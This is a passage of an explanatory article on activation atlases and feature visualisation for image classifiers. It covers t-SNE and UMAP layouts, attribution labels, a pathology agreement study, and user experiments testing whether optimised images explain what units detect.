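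On the map, t-SNE measures similarity by 1/(1 + d²), which falls off much more slowly. If B is at distance 1 on the map, C has to be about 10 away for its share to be 0.02. A distance of 3 has become 10. This stretching gives groups of neighbours room to separate instead of crowding in the middle.

The algorithm then averages the shares that i and j assign to each other and scales them so that all pairs add up to 1. It moves the points around the map to minimise

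Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

where p is a pair's share among the hidden states and q is its share on the map. If a pair has p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which means that the map has pulled neighbours apart, it adds 0.23 to the total. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 adds −0.02. Putting strangers together costs something only indirectly, because the map's shares must also add up to 1 and less remains for real neighbours.

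UMAP, introduced by McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) in *UMAP*, starts with a network of links. It connects each hidden state to its nearest neighbours (20 of them in the atlas code) and gives closer neighbours stronger links. It then looks for a layout whose closeness matches the links, by minimising a cross-entropy, as *An Analytical Survey on Recent Trends in High Dimensional Data Visualization* (2021) describes. For a pair with link strength v and closeness w on the map, both between 0 and 1, the cost is

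v ln(v/w) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − w))

The first term is large when linked points are far apart, and the second is large when unlinked points are close together. UMAP pulls linked points together more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters are usually tighter.

The atlas code measures closeness by cosine similarity, so it ignores how strongly a patch activates the units overall. Hidden states in the same cell usually have similar patterns of activation, but the distance between two far-apart regions of the map means little. According to *FUnc-SNE* (2025), both algorithms lose the largest-scale structure in exchange for showing finer clusters.

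### Making a picture of each average

To make a picture of an average v, one could maximise the dot product h·v, where h is the hidden state at one position in the generated image. The trouble is that a dot product can be large simply because h is large. Carter and colleagues multiply it by a power n of the cosine similarity:

(h·v) × cosⁿ(h, v) = (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Take the target v = (1, 0) and n = 2, and compare two images whose hidden states are (4, 4) and (3, 0):

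| Hidden state | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Cosine squared | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The plain dot product is higher for (4, 4), although half of that activation is in a unit that the target doesn't include. The weighted score is higher for (3, 0), which points in exactly the target direction. Raising the cosine to a higher power penalises misalignment more. The reference code uses n = 4, which lowers the score of (4, 4) to 1. It also sets a minimum of 0.1 for the cosine term, probably because a noise image starts with a cosine near zero, and raising that to the fourth power would leave almost no gradient for the search.

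For a given direction, the score is proportional to the vector's length, so (6, 0) scores twice as much as (3, 0). Each image in an atlas is therefore optimised to produce the same pattern of activation as the average, as strongly as possible, within the usual restrictions against speckle. This is not strictly inversion of the kind Mahendran and Vedaldi did.

Carter and colleagues also adjust the target by whitening, which corrects for units that are always very active or that tend to be active together. The simplest version divides each entry by that unit's average squared value. Suppose unit 1 is typically around 10 and unit 2 around 1, and a cell's average is (10, 2). Unit 1 accounts for almost all of this vector's length, even though it is at its normal level. Dividing by 100 and 1 gives (0.1, 2), so the search now concentrates on unit 2, which is twice as active as usual. Carter and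 colleagues found that whitening can improve the pictures, but they do not fully understand why.

### Labelling cells by attribution

Each cell also has a label, such as "seashore", for the category that its hidden states support most. This comes from attribution. For a hidden state h and a category c, the formula is

attribution = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The formula multiplies each unit's activation by the slope of the category's score with respect to that unit, and adds up the results. For example, if h is (3, 2) and the slopes for "fireboat" are (2, −3), unit 1 contributes 6 and unit 2 contributes −6, so the attribution is zero. A patch of lawn that activated neither unit would also have an attribution of zero. A total of zero can therefore mean either that strong evidence for and against the category cancelled out or that there was no evidence.

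A cell's attribution is the average of the attributions of all the hidden states in it, so positive and negative contributions can cancel here too. If half of the hidden states raise the "fireboat" score for their photographs by 4 and the other half lower it by 4, the cell's attribution is zero.

At mixed5b, the formula is exact, because only averaging and weighted sums follow that layer. At earlier layers it is a linear approximation, which can be wrong. Suppose a score is max(0, h − 2) and h is 5. The slope is 1, so the attribution is 5, but setting h to zero would lower the score by only 3. The slopes also depend on the rest of the photograph, so the same hidden state can have different attributions in two photographs. In early layers, the average attributions are very small and the labels fairly arbitrary.

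Some layers of InceptionV1 keep only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient passes entirely to that value and becomes noisy. Carter and colleagues smooth the gradient by dividing it among the window's values in proportion to their activation, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had done. With values of 6 and 3 in a window, the first receives two thirds of the gradient and the second one third. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that many attribution methods may be unreliable, but argues that they are well founded between adjacent layers and more consistent for high-level features than for pixels.

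### Atlases for one category or two

A full atlas contains much more than a reader needs to understand a single category. One option is to keep the map and fade out the cells with little attribution to that category. The other is to build a class activation atlas, which discards the irrelevant hidden states and makes a new map from the rest. For these smaller atlases, Carter and colleagues generally got better results from t-SNE than from UMAP. They suspect this is because the data are much sparser.

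There are two ways to decide which hidden states to keep. Filtering by rank keeps those that support the chosen category more than any other category. Filtering by magnitude keeps those whose attribution to the category is above some threshold, even if they support another category more. Suppose we want an atlas for "snorkel" and three patches have these attributions:

| Patch | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another category | Kept by rank | Kept by magnitude (above 1) |
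|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain water | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Fish | 2 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Diving mask | 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Filtering by rank leaves out the fish, although fish contribute considerably to "snorkel". Filtering by magnitude leaves out the water, which contributes weakly but mostly to "snorkel". The two filters can also be combined.

To compare two similar categories, such as "snorkel" and "scuba diver", Carter and colleagues filter hidden states by magnitude and plot the difference between the two attributions on the horizontal axis. t-SNE sets only the vertical positions, placing similar hidden states at similar heights. A hidden state with an attribution of 5 to "snorkel" and 1 to "scuba diver" lies well towards the "snorkel" side, while one with 5 for both lies in the middle because it doesn't help separate them. Pictures near the sides suggest what the network uses to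 tell the categories apart, and one can test this by adding the objects they show to photographs.

### Changes for a vision transformer

In a vision transformer, as in a language model, attention brings in information from other positions, so the hidden state at a patch may mostly represent something elsewhere in the image. This would make an atlas built from randomly chosen positions harder to interpret.

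In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Computational Pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using the class token, an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. The classifier computes its category scores from this token's final hidden state. Each image therefore contributes one hidden state, which describes the whole image. Their network is UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue, to which they added a trained classification layer.

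They place the hidden states on a map with t-SNE, which the 2019 code already offered as an option. They use a 10 by 10 grid for a dataset with nine types of colorectal tissue, and a 20 by 20 grid for several sets of cancer images. They average the hidden states in each cell as before, but make the pictures with the squared error of Mahendran and Vedaldi, starting from a random image and running the search for 8192 steps.

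Squared error also fixes the length of the hidden state. For the target (1, 0), the error is 25 for (4, 4), 4 for (3, 0) and zero only for (1, 0). Length matters because averages are often shorter than the hidden states that went into them. The average of (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (2, 2), which has a length of 2.8 instead of 4. Minimising squared error favours an image that activates the network this weakly, whereas the cosine-weighted score would favour a much stronger activation at the same angle. The two objectives could therefore produce quite different pictures for a varied cell.

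The attribution formula stays the same and is applied to each class token before averaging. Gustav and colleagues inspected atlases built from the colorectal images for all 24 layers and chose layer 14. Earlier layers mostly contained low-level features and did not separate the tissue types well, while later ones gave more detailed pictures but split the map into specialised fragments.

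## What activation atlases show and what they hide

The atlas of mixed4c, a layer in the middle of InceptionV1, has animal heads in its top left corner. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes them as mammal eyes, fur and noses, with little sign of particular species. Fur and backs appear below them, followed by legs on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, beaches and water. Other regions contain printed text, people, and round fruit sorted mostly by colour.

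The labels show links that the pictures don't. Cells that show only water support "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore", so a patch of sea raises the scores of animals that live in it. These labels also include "lakeside" and "hippopotamus", so this layer apparently doesn't distinguish much between lakes and oceans. ImageNet has very few categories for people, but people appear in many of its photographs. The atlas has a separate region for them, where cells support labels for things that people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie".

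### From textures to categories

At mixed3b, an early layer, the cells show textures and simple patterns. At mixed4c they show things that many categories share, such as eyes and leaves, and at mixed5b, just before the output, they correspond more closely to single categories. Concepts also merge in later layers. Sand and water are separate at mixed4c, where both support the category "sandbar", but at mixed5b one picture contains both.

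In the best-known example, the cells at layer mixed4d that support the class "fireboat" form separate clusters of windows, cranes and water. The window cells support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network has to use the water to help tell the two classes apart. Carter and colleagues summarise this as "Windows + crane + water" and say they cherry-picked the example for brevity.

The plus signs are a guess, because attribution doesn't reveal how later layers combine the parts. Suppose crane and water both have the value 1. Each then has an attribution of 1, whether the "fireboat" score is their sum or their product. But without the water, the sum falls to 1 and the product falls to 0.

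Comparing pairs of similar categories produced more surprising results. In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the "scuba diver" side shows a round, shiny, metallic object, and the hidden states behind that picture strongly support "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues think that the network recognises air tanks with its locomotive detectors. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a picture that could show either the red stitching on a baseball or a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The hidden states behind it support "baseball" more than any other category.

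### Testing an atlas with pasted pictures

If one detector responds to both stitching and teeth, pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale might make the network classify the whale as a great white shark. Carter and colleagues tried this, and it worked. When they used a larger baseball, the network classified the image as a baseball instead.

An example with invented numbers shows how a shared detector could cause both changes. Suppose the photograph's scores are 10 for "grey whale", 8 for "great white shark" and 2 for "baseball", and each unit of activation in the detector adds 1 to the shark score and 1.5 to the baseball score. A small ball that adds 3 units raises the shark score to 11 and the baseball score to 6.5, so "great white shark" has the highest score. A large ball that adds 15 units raises them to 23 and 24.5, so "baseball" has the highest score.

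One photograph is weak evidence, so Carter and colleagues tested ten pasted pictures per comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original category. They also pasted patches of random noise to check whether the pictures worked merely by covering up evidence for the original category. The pictures changed the classification to the intended category in about 40% of photographs. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size raised this to about half. If the results in each corner were independent, at least one of four tries at 40% would succeed 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). Success therefore seems to depend much more on the photograph and the pasted picture than on the position.

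The test shows that people can use an atlas to predict mistakes they would not otherwise have expected, which is much better evidence than a plausible-looking picture. The test does not show that the shared detector causes the mistakes, because a pasted baseball changes hidden states in every layer and any of those changes could raise the shark score. To check this, researchers would have to suppress the detector and see whether the baseball still raised the score.

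The test also covered only one network and comparisons that people had selected. Carter and colleagues warn that not every comparison reveals such a weakness, and that adversarial patches, which a computer optimises to fool a classifier, work far more reliably. The patches' greater reliability matters little here, since the aim was to check an interpretation.

### What sampling and averaging leave out

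An atlas can show only the kinds of hidden state in its sample. Carter and colleagues sampled the training photographs to find out what the network had learned to recognise. They noticed that the people in the atlas have a uniform skin colour, and suspected that this reflects the photographs. Rare features can be missing from the atlas even when they are in the sample. If a feature occurs in one patch out of 10,000, a sample of 100,000 hidden states contains about ten examples. Even if all ten fall in the same otherwise empty cell, the reference code leaves that cell blank.

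An atlas also hides how hidden states are made up of parts. The shark's mouth and the baseball may share a direction, but nothing on a full atlas connects two distant cells that have a direction in common. Nor does an atlas help anyone predict a combination that the sample lacks, such as a crane in a desert. Carter and colleagues accept this as a cost of sampling. (Maps of dictionary features, which place directions instead of whole hidden states, deal with part of the problem.)

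Averaging can also produce activations unlike those of any real patch. Suppose unit 1 detects cats, unit 2 detects cars, and every patch in the sample contains only one of them. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), and no patch in the sample produced anything like it. The atlas would still include a picture of this average, perhaps a furry car. The cosine-weighted score also favours strong activation, so the picture's activations might reach (3, 3), which is even further from any real patch.

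Hidden states this different should rarely share a cell, but a milder version of the problem can occur whenever the states in a cell surround an empty middle. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, which represents no day. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that drawing a grid on a flat map, unlike clustering, does not guarantee that the states in a cell are close together in the original space. Showing a few real patches next to each synthetic picture would expose the worst cases.

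### What the flat map distorts

The layout can mislead because t-SNE's shares of similarity depend only on differences between squared distances. In the earlier example, point A had neighbours at distances 1 and 3, with shares of 0.98 and 0.02. If we add 100 to both squared distances, the distances become 10.05 and 10.44, so the second neighbour is only 4% further away than the first, instead of three times as far. The shares stay the same because the extra term cancels out.

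Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that the same map, even one with perfectly separate clusters, can come from data with almost no separation. They also changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most about 1%, and t-SNE produced strikingly different maps depending on the changes. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and earlier theorems guarantee that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data stay separate on the map. But we can't infer the size of a gap between hidden states from a gap on a t-SNE map, and t-SNE can't show that one hidden state is extremely far from all the others.

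A gap may appear in the middle of a continuous range. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) took two overlapping clouds of points and moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way along, its position on the t-SNE map jumped from one cluster to the other. They found similar jumps with other methods in the same family, which includes UMAP.

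In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took a classifier trained on everyday objects and animals and mapped its hidden states for its usual images and for photographs of textures, which were not in its training data. Some textures landed inside tidy clusters of deer, trucks and cars, although their hidden states were ambiguous before the mapping. An activation atlas would include such textures in a cell's average.

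In the 2019 atlases, Carter and colleagues describe a vague "mammalian" area at mixed4a that becomes several distinct "peninsulas" by mixed4e. Later layers probably separate these concepts better, but the boundaries between the peninsulas could partly come from the layout.

Researchers, mostly biologists who use the same maps for measurements of single cells, disagree about how much of the neighbourhood structure survives. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after mapping. The average Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of distinct neighbours that appear in both lists, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share only about 14 of their 30 neighbours. They conclude that these maps do more harm than good for exploring data.

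Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) agree in their reply, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, that the maps distort distances and lose many exact neighbours. When they counted ten neighbours per cell, the maps preserved fewer than 40% of them. But when they predicted each cell's type from its neighbours on the map, they were right more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for a simple linear projection. Most of the original type labels came from clustering, which might favour such maps, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

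If hidden states behave similarly, an atlas is fairly reliable for seeing which broad kinds of thing group together, such as animal heads, but much less reliable for seeing what belongs in a particular small cell. Lause and colleagues recommend using these maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses in the original space, which seems right for atlases too.

Paths across an atlas need this check most. Carter and colleagues traced several, including one from a single person to a crowd, one from water through beach to rocky cliffs, and one along which plants become blurrier. They suggest the network could use blur to judge an object's size, since close-up photographs of insects tend to have blurry backgrounds. But they drew the paths after making the map, and say they don't know what the paths look like in the original space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear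 data embeddings* lists non-existent trajectories among the known artefacts of t-SNE and UMAP.

Suppose a path runs through three cells with averages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On the map, it looks like a progression from the first cell through the second to the third. In the original space, the three averages are equally far apart, so the second is no closer to the third than the first is. One could test the crowd path by collecting photographs of one, two, five and twenty people and measuring whether the network's hidden states move steadily along some direction as the number of people increases.

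### Comparing settings, layers and networks

The choice of projection method and its settings can change what a reader concludes. Liu and colleagues found that t-SNE breaks data into many small, spurious clusters when its perplexity (roughly, the number of neighbours each point has) is too low. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tried UMAP before settling on t-SNE. UMAP gave compact clusters with large empty regions between them, while t-SNE showed more gradual transitions. A reader who saw only the UMAP version might well have concluded that the network separates the tissues more sharply.

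Atlases of two layers or two networks are hard to compare because similar features appear in unrelated places, so the reader has to match regions by eye. Carter and colleagues say that atlases of two slightly different models reveal almost nothing about how the models differ, and that atlases are therefore inadequate for helping researchers improve a model. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) nevertheless used atlases to study how a network's width affects its features.

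More recent work on language models tries to build a common map. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) aligns a new model's hidden states with an existing space of labelled concepts. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) attaches new models to a fixed set of shared features, and *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups dictionary features into larger regions. All three use the word "atlas", but their atlases contain labelled features instead of optimised images.

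*TopoAct* (2019) replaces the atlas's grid with a graph of clusters, built from InceptionV1's hidden states for 300,000 images. Its method, called mapper, divides the hidden states into overlapping groups, finds clusters in each group, and links clusters that share members. Each cluster gets a picture of its average hidden state, as each grid cell does in an ordinary atlas. The graph can show branches and loops that are hard to detect on a flat map, but some of the pictures are still difficult to interpret.

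*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) makes an atlas of the different ways images excite or inhibit a single unit. This helped to explain unit 9 of mixed3b, which is inhibited by smooth, low-frequency patterns. The atlas suggests that inhibition keeps the unit's response moderate on images that would otherwise excite it too much. Driving the unit far below zero would achieve little, since the network turns negative values into zero. To check the finished pictures, the method also runs each one back through the network and colours its border by the unit's actual activation, and ordinary atlases could use a similar check.

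### Whether pathologists can read the pictures

The pathology study is the most careful test of whether people agree about what an atlas shows. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labelled real tissue patches, class visualisations (images optimised to raise one category's score) and atlas images. They worked independently, saw the images in random order without the reference labels, and could mark an image as uncertain.

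Gustav and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over images, and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose four raters, who make six pairs, label two images. All four label the first image "muscle", so all six pairs agree. One labels the second image "muscle" and three label it "stroma" (connective tissue), so three pairs agree. P is then (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Five of the eight labels are "muscle" and three are "stroma", so Pₑ is (5/8)² + (3/8)² = 0.53, and kappa is 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

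The preprint of March 2026 gives these results:

| Images | Categories | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real patches | Nine tissue types | 0.75 |
| Class visualisations | Nine tissue types | 0.31 |
| Atlas | Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Atlas | Five cancers, adenocarcinomas merged | 0.82 |
| Atlas | Five cancers, all separate | 0.59 |
| Atlas | Eight cancers, adenocarcinomas merged | 0.30 |
| Atlas | Eleven cancers, adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
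| Atlas | Eleven cancers, all separate | 0.11 |

If all nine tissue labels were equally common, the first three figures would correspond to agreement on 78%, 39% and 63% of pairs. Atlas pictures probably do better than class visualisations because they are made to match the average of real hidden states, while class visualisations are made to maximise a score.

The preprint's abstract reports agreement of 0.82 for coarse cancer groupings, but that figure comes from the easiest task. Merging the adenocarcinomas (cancers that start in gland tissue) puts colon and rectal cancer together, which leaves only sarcoma, lymphoma and melanoma to distinguish from them. With more cancers, agreement on merged groups was much lower. The lowest figure, 0.11, is also doubtful. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle missing labels, is 0.24 for the same images. The journal version, published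 in September, says that one of its kappas for separate cancers is based on fewer than half of the atlas pictures, because the rest had at least one uncertain label. The difference between 0.11 and 0.24 suggests that this kappa is the 0.11.

The pathologists also agreed less about real images when the categories were harder to distinguish. The preprint concludes from this parallel that the ambiguity comes from the tissue, not the visualisations. The journal version says only that the two seem to vary together, and that the layout of an atlas does not measure how far apart the hidden states are.

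The caution is justified because the study's results show that the pictures lose information. Agreement on the same nine tissue types fell from 0.75 to 0.31 when class visualisations replaced real patches, and real patches did better in all 42 comparisons in the journal version. The classifier also picked the correct cancer out of eleven for 86% of patches, so the network as a whole separates cancers that the pathologists could hardly tell apart in the atlas.

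One possible reason for this is that the atlas uses layer 14, which may not separate the cancers yet, while the classifier uses the last of the 24 layers. Another is that layer 14 does separate them, but in a way that the averaged pictures fail to show. Training a classifier on layer 14 would help distinguish these explanations, and so would asking the pathologists to label real patches from the ambiguous cells. If they agreed about those patches, the problem would be the pictures.

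There is some evidence that the pictures for the nine tissue types match what the network computes. Labels assigned by attribution, without looking at the pictures, agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another. But both versions state that the study measures agreement between people, not causal faithfulness. All four pathologists might recognise lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, in a picture even if the classifier relied on something else, such as the colour of the stain. A more direct test would be a version of the 2019 patch test, pasting lymphocytes into an image of muscle and checking how the scores change.

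## Whether feature visualisations explain what a unit does

People can agree about what a picture shows and still learn little about the unit it was made for. The case for treating a feature visualisation as an explanation runs roughly like this:

1. The optimised image activates the unit more strongly than other images do.
2. People can see what the image contains.
3. The unit responds to the same things in ordinary photographs.
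4. So people who look at the image learn what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs.

The third statement does not follow from the first, although it seems to and is therefore easy to overlook. The input that activates a unit most strongly may be a mixture that no photograph contains.

### Whether the image maximises the unit

Whether a feature visualisation explains what a unit does depends on the network and the method. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that images made with the 2017 method usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. The gap was smaller in a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, where some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its optimised image did.

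Görgün and colleagues got a different result on an ordinary ResNet-50 when they compared optimised images with the 50 photographs that most activated each unit. Their scores imply that a MACO image activated the unit more strongly than one of those photographs only 26% of the time, compared with 31% for an image made with the 2017 method and 56% for a VITAL image. The results may differ because Görgün and colleagues ran the 2017 method with MACO's crops and noise, which reduce activation in exchange for realism. It is worth measuring an optimised image's activation before calling it the input that activates the unit most.

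### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

If a picture explains a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first to test this for units in the middle of a network. On each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it very little. The references were either photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 method. Participants then saw two new photographs, one that produced an extremely high activation and one that produced an extremely low one, and chose which activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

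The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without any references, they were close to chance. If we assume that they knew the answer on some trials and guessed on the rest, they knew it on 64% of trials with synthetic references (0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82) and 84% with photographs.

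A second experiment with 23 participants gave a wider gap, 72% against 91%. People who had worked with such networks did no better than people who hadn't. Units that the experimenters had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative. Participants' ratings of how intuitive the synthetic images were varied widely and were neutral on average.

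One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural images. On that view, the test is unfair only for the less common purpose of explaining how units respond to unnatural images.

A more serious problem is that participants can answer correctly by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show maize, a photograph of maize is probably the wrong answer, whatever the unit detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it detects. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50 still chose correctly 60.0% of the time, and the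 46 tested on a vision transformer did so 53.6% of the time. Some of the accuracy in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from the weakly activating images.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested only InceptionV1, the network for which researchers had largely tuned the 2017 method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task on nine networks, with 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets had between about a million and 400 million images.

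None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and synthetic images were less helpful for every one. The comparison slightly disadvantages synthetic images, because there was no generally accepted way to make them for vision transformers at the time. The small differences between networks also depend on the elimination problem. ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, but ResNet-50 was only 23 points above the baseline that Colin and colleagues measured, while the transformer was 26 or 27 points above its own baseline.

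The most damaging result came when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder on two of the networks. They kept the same references but took the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and made a similar change at the low end. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic images.

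Some drop is expected, because the activations of the two test photographs are now closer together. The activations also tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so there was no sign that the units were doing something different at the 99th percentile. People apparently learned from the synthetic images about a unit's few most extreme photographs but little about the rest, which is a problem for the third statement in the argument.

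### Predicting the effect of hiding part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualisation could reply that these experiments do not test its main advantage, the ability to separate things that occur together in photographs. If they are right, people who have seen an optimised image should be better at predicting which part of a photograph affects the unit.

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this prediction with 323 crowd workers and two of the experimenters. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants chose the copy that activates the unit more. Each kind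 of reference had its own group of 50 crowd workers:

| References | Crowd workers | Experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs did. Simple rules that use no reference images were nearly as accurate. Choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible gives 63% accuracy, and so does choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. The experimenters' own scores suggest that inattentive crowd workers were not the problem.

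One weakness of the task is that a fixed square often can't cover exactly the part of the photograph that matters. In some trials the two copies had quite similar activations, and accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. This weakness could hide a small advantage for synthetic images, but it gives no reason to believe there is a large one.

Later studies gave people the same kind of task with newer visualisations. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 participants did the task for units in the output layer, and the kind of visualisation they saw significantly affected their accuracy. These units stand for whole categories, so it is fairly easy to guess, for example, that a covered dog matters.

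Görgün and colleagues tested 42 people on four category units and nine inner units of ResNet-50. For the inner units, accuracy was 95% with VITAL's images, 89% with MACO's and 87% with the 2017 method's. These figures are much higher than those from 2021, but the questions were probably easier, since even the 2017 method scored 20 points higher than it did then. The reported results don't include a group that saw photographs or a group that saw no reference images. VITAL's images seem more useful than older synthetic ones, but we can't tell whether they are more useful than photographs.

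### Whether newer images are easier to read

VITAL's main user study, with 58 participants, addressed the argument's second statement, that people can see what an image contains. Participants rated how well images matched a category's name and how well images for inner units matched real patches that activate those units. VITAL's images got far more scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 than the other methods' images. Participants also described other images in their own words, and a text model compared these descriptions with the correct category names. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods, on a scale where 1 means an identical meaning.

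This is good evidence that people recognise what VITAL's images show, although they still had trouble with complicated scenes such as an ambulance. The ratings for inner units are weaker evidence, because VITAL uses patches of this kind as its references. People did not have to predict an activation in any of the three tasks.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong photograph. In one, participants clicked where they thought a feature was active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in words. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature and heatmaps of where it was active in them.

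The score for a click depends on p, the share of the photograph with less activation than the clicked point, and on m, the share with less than average activation. Above the average, it is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m)

If a feature is active in a small spot, its activation may be below average across 80% of the photograph. A click on a point with higher activation than 90% of the photograph then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. A click on a point with exactly average activation scores 0.5, which counts as chance however widely the feature's activation is spread.

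The 377 participants whose answers counted had a median score of 86 out of 100 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs. The medians for the four general-purpose models of similar size (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were between 71 and 80. People can therefore learn roughly where a feature will be active, at least when they see all three kinds of evidence. The study doesn't isolate the synthetic image's contribution.

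It also found that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have read an image correctly. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between descriptions.

### How a network processes synthetic images

Another way to test the third statement is to look inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues argue that if an optimised image of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. They checked this on an ordinary InceptionV1, using images optimised for units in the output layer because we know which category each of those units stands for.

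For each layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the activations from two images across all units and positions. This measure depends only on the order of the values, so a synthetic image doesn't get a lower correlation merely because it activates the units more strongly. For example, if one image produces activations of (9, 5, 2, 0) in four units and another produces (90, 70, 8, 1), the correlation is 1.

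They then put the result on a scale between two baselines. Two photographs of the same category define 1, and two photographs of different categories define 0:

similarity = (r(synthetic, same category) − r(different)) / (r(same) − r(different))

For example, if the correlation were 0.5 between photographs of the same category, 0.3 between photographs of different categories, and 0.32 between a synthetic image and a photograph of its category, the similarity would be (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

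The similarity was close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In the earlier layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a synthetic cat as to a photograph of a pizza. These results are averages over ten random categories with ten synthetic images each, because comparing all the photographs in all 1000 categories would have taken about 1800 years of computing.

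The synthetic images' unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this result. Geirhos and colleagues calculated new baselines from two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet categories. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same category from these collections still had much more similar activations than a synthetic image and a photograph did.

They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That seems right about how the network reaches its answer, but the picture may still be right about what the unit detects. The correlation gives equal weight to every unit at every position, including the many that have nothing to do with cats. A synthetic image with six cat faces and no sofa would differ from a photograph in most of these values, even if the units that matter for "cat" responded normally. Repeating the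 comparison with only the units that contribute most to the category would help settle this.

The comparison also covered only the 2017 method. VITAL would probably do better, since it matches the distribution of activations in real photographs, but passing the check would not be enough to show that its images explain what a unit does. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a grass-detecting unit in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check and still mislead people about what the unit detects.

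### What a maximum can and cannot pin down

Geirhos and colleagues also show that somebody with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show almost anything while it still processes photographs as before. They then prove a set of theorems that establish when a visualisation is guaranteed to be informative.

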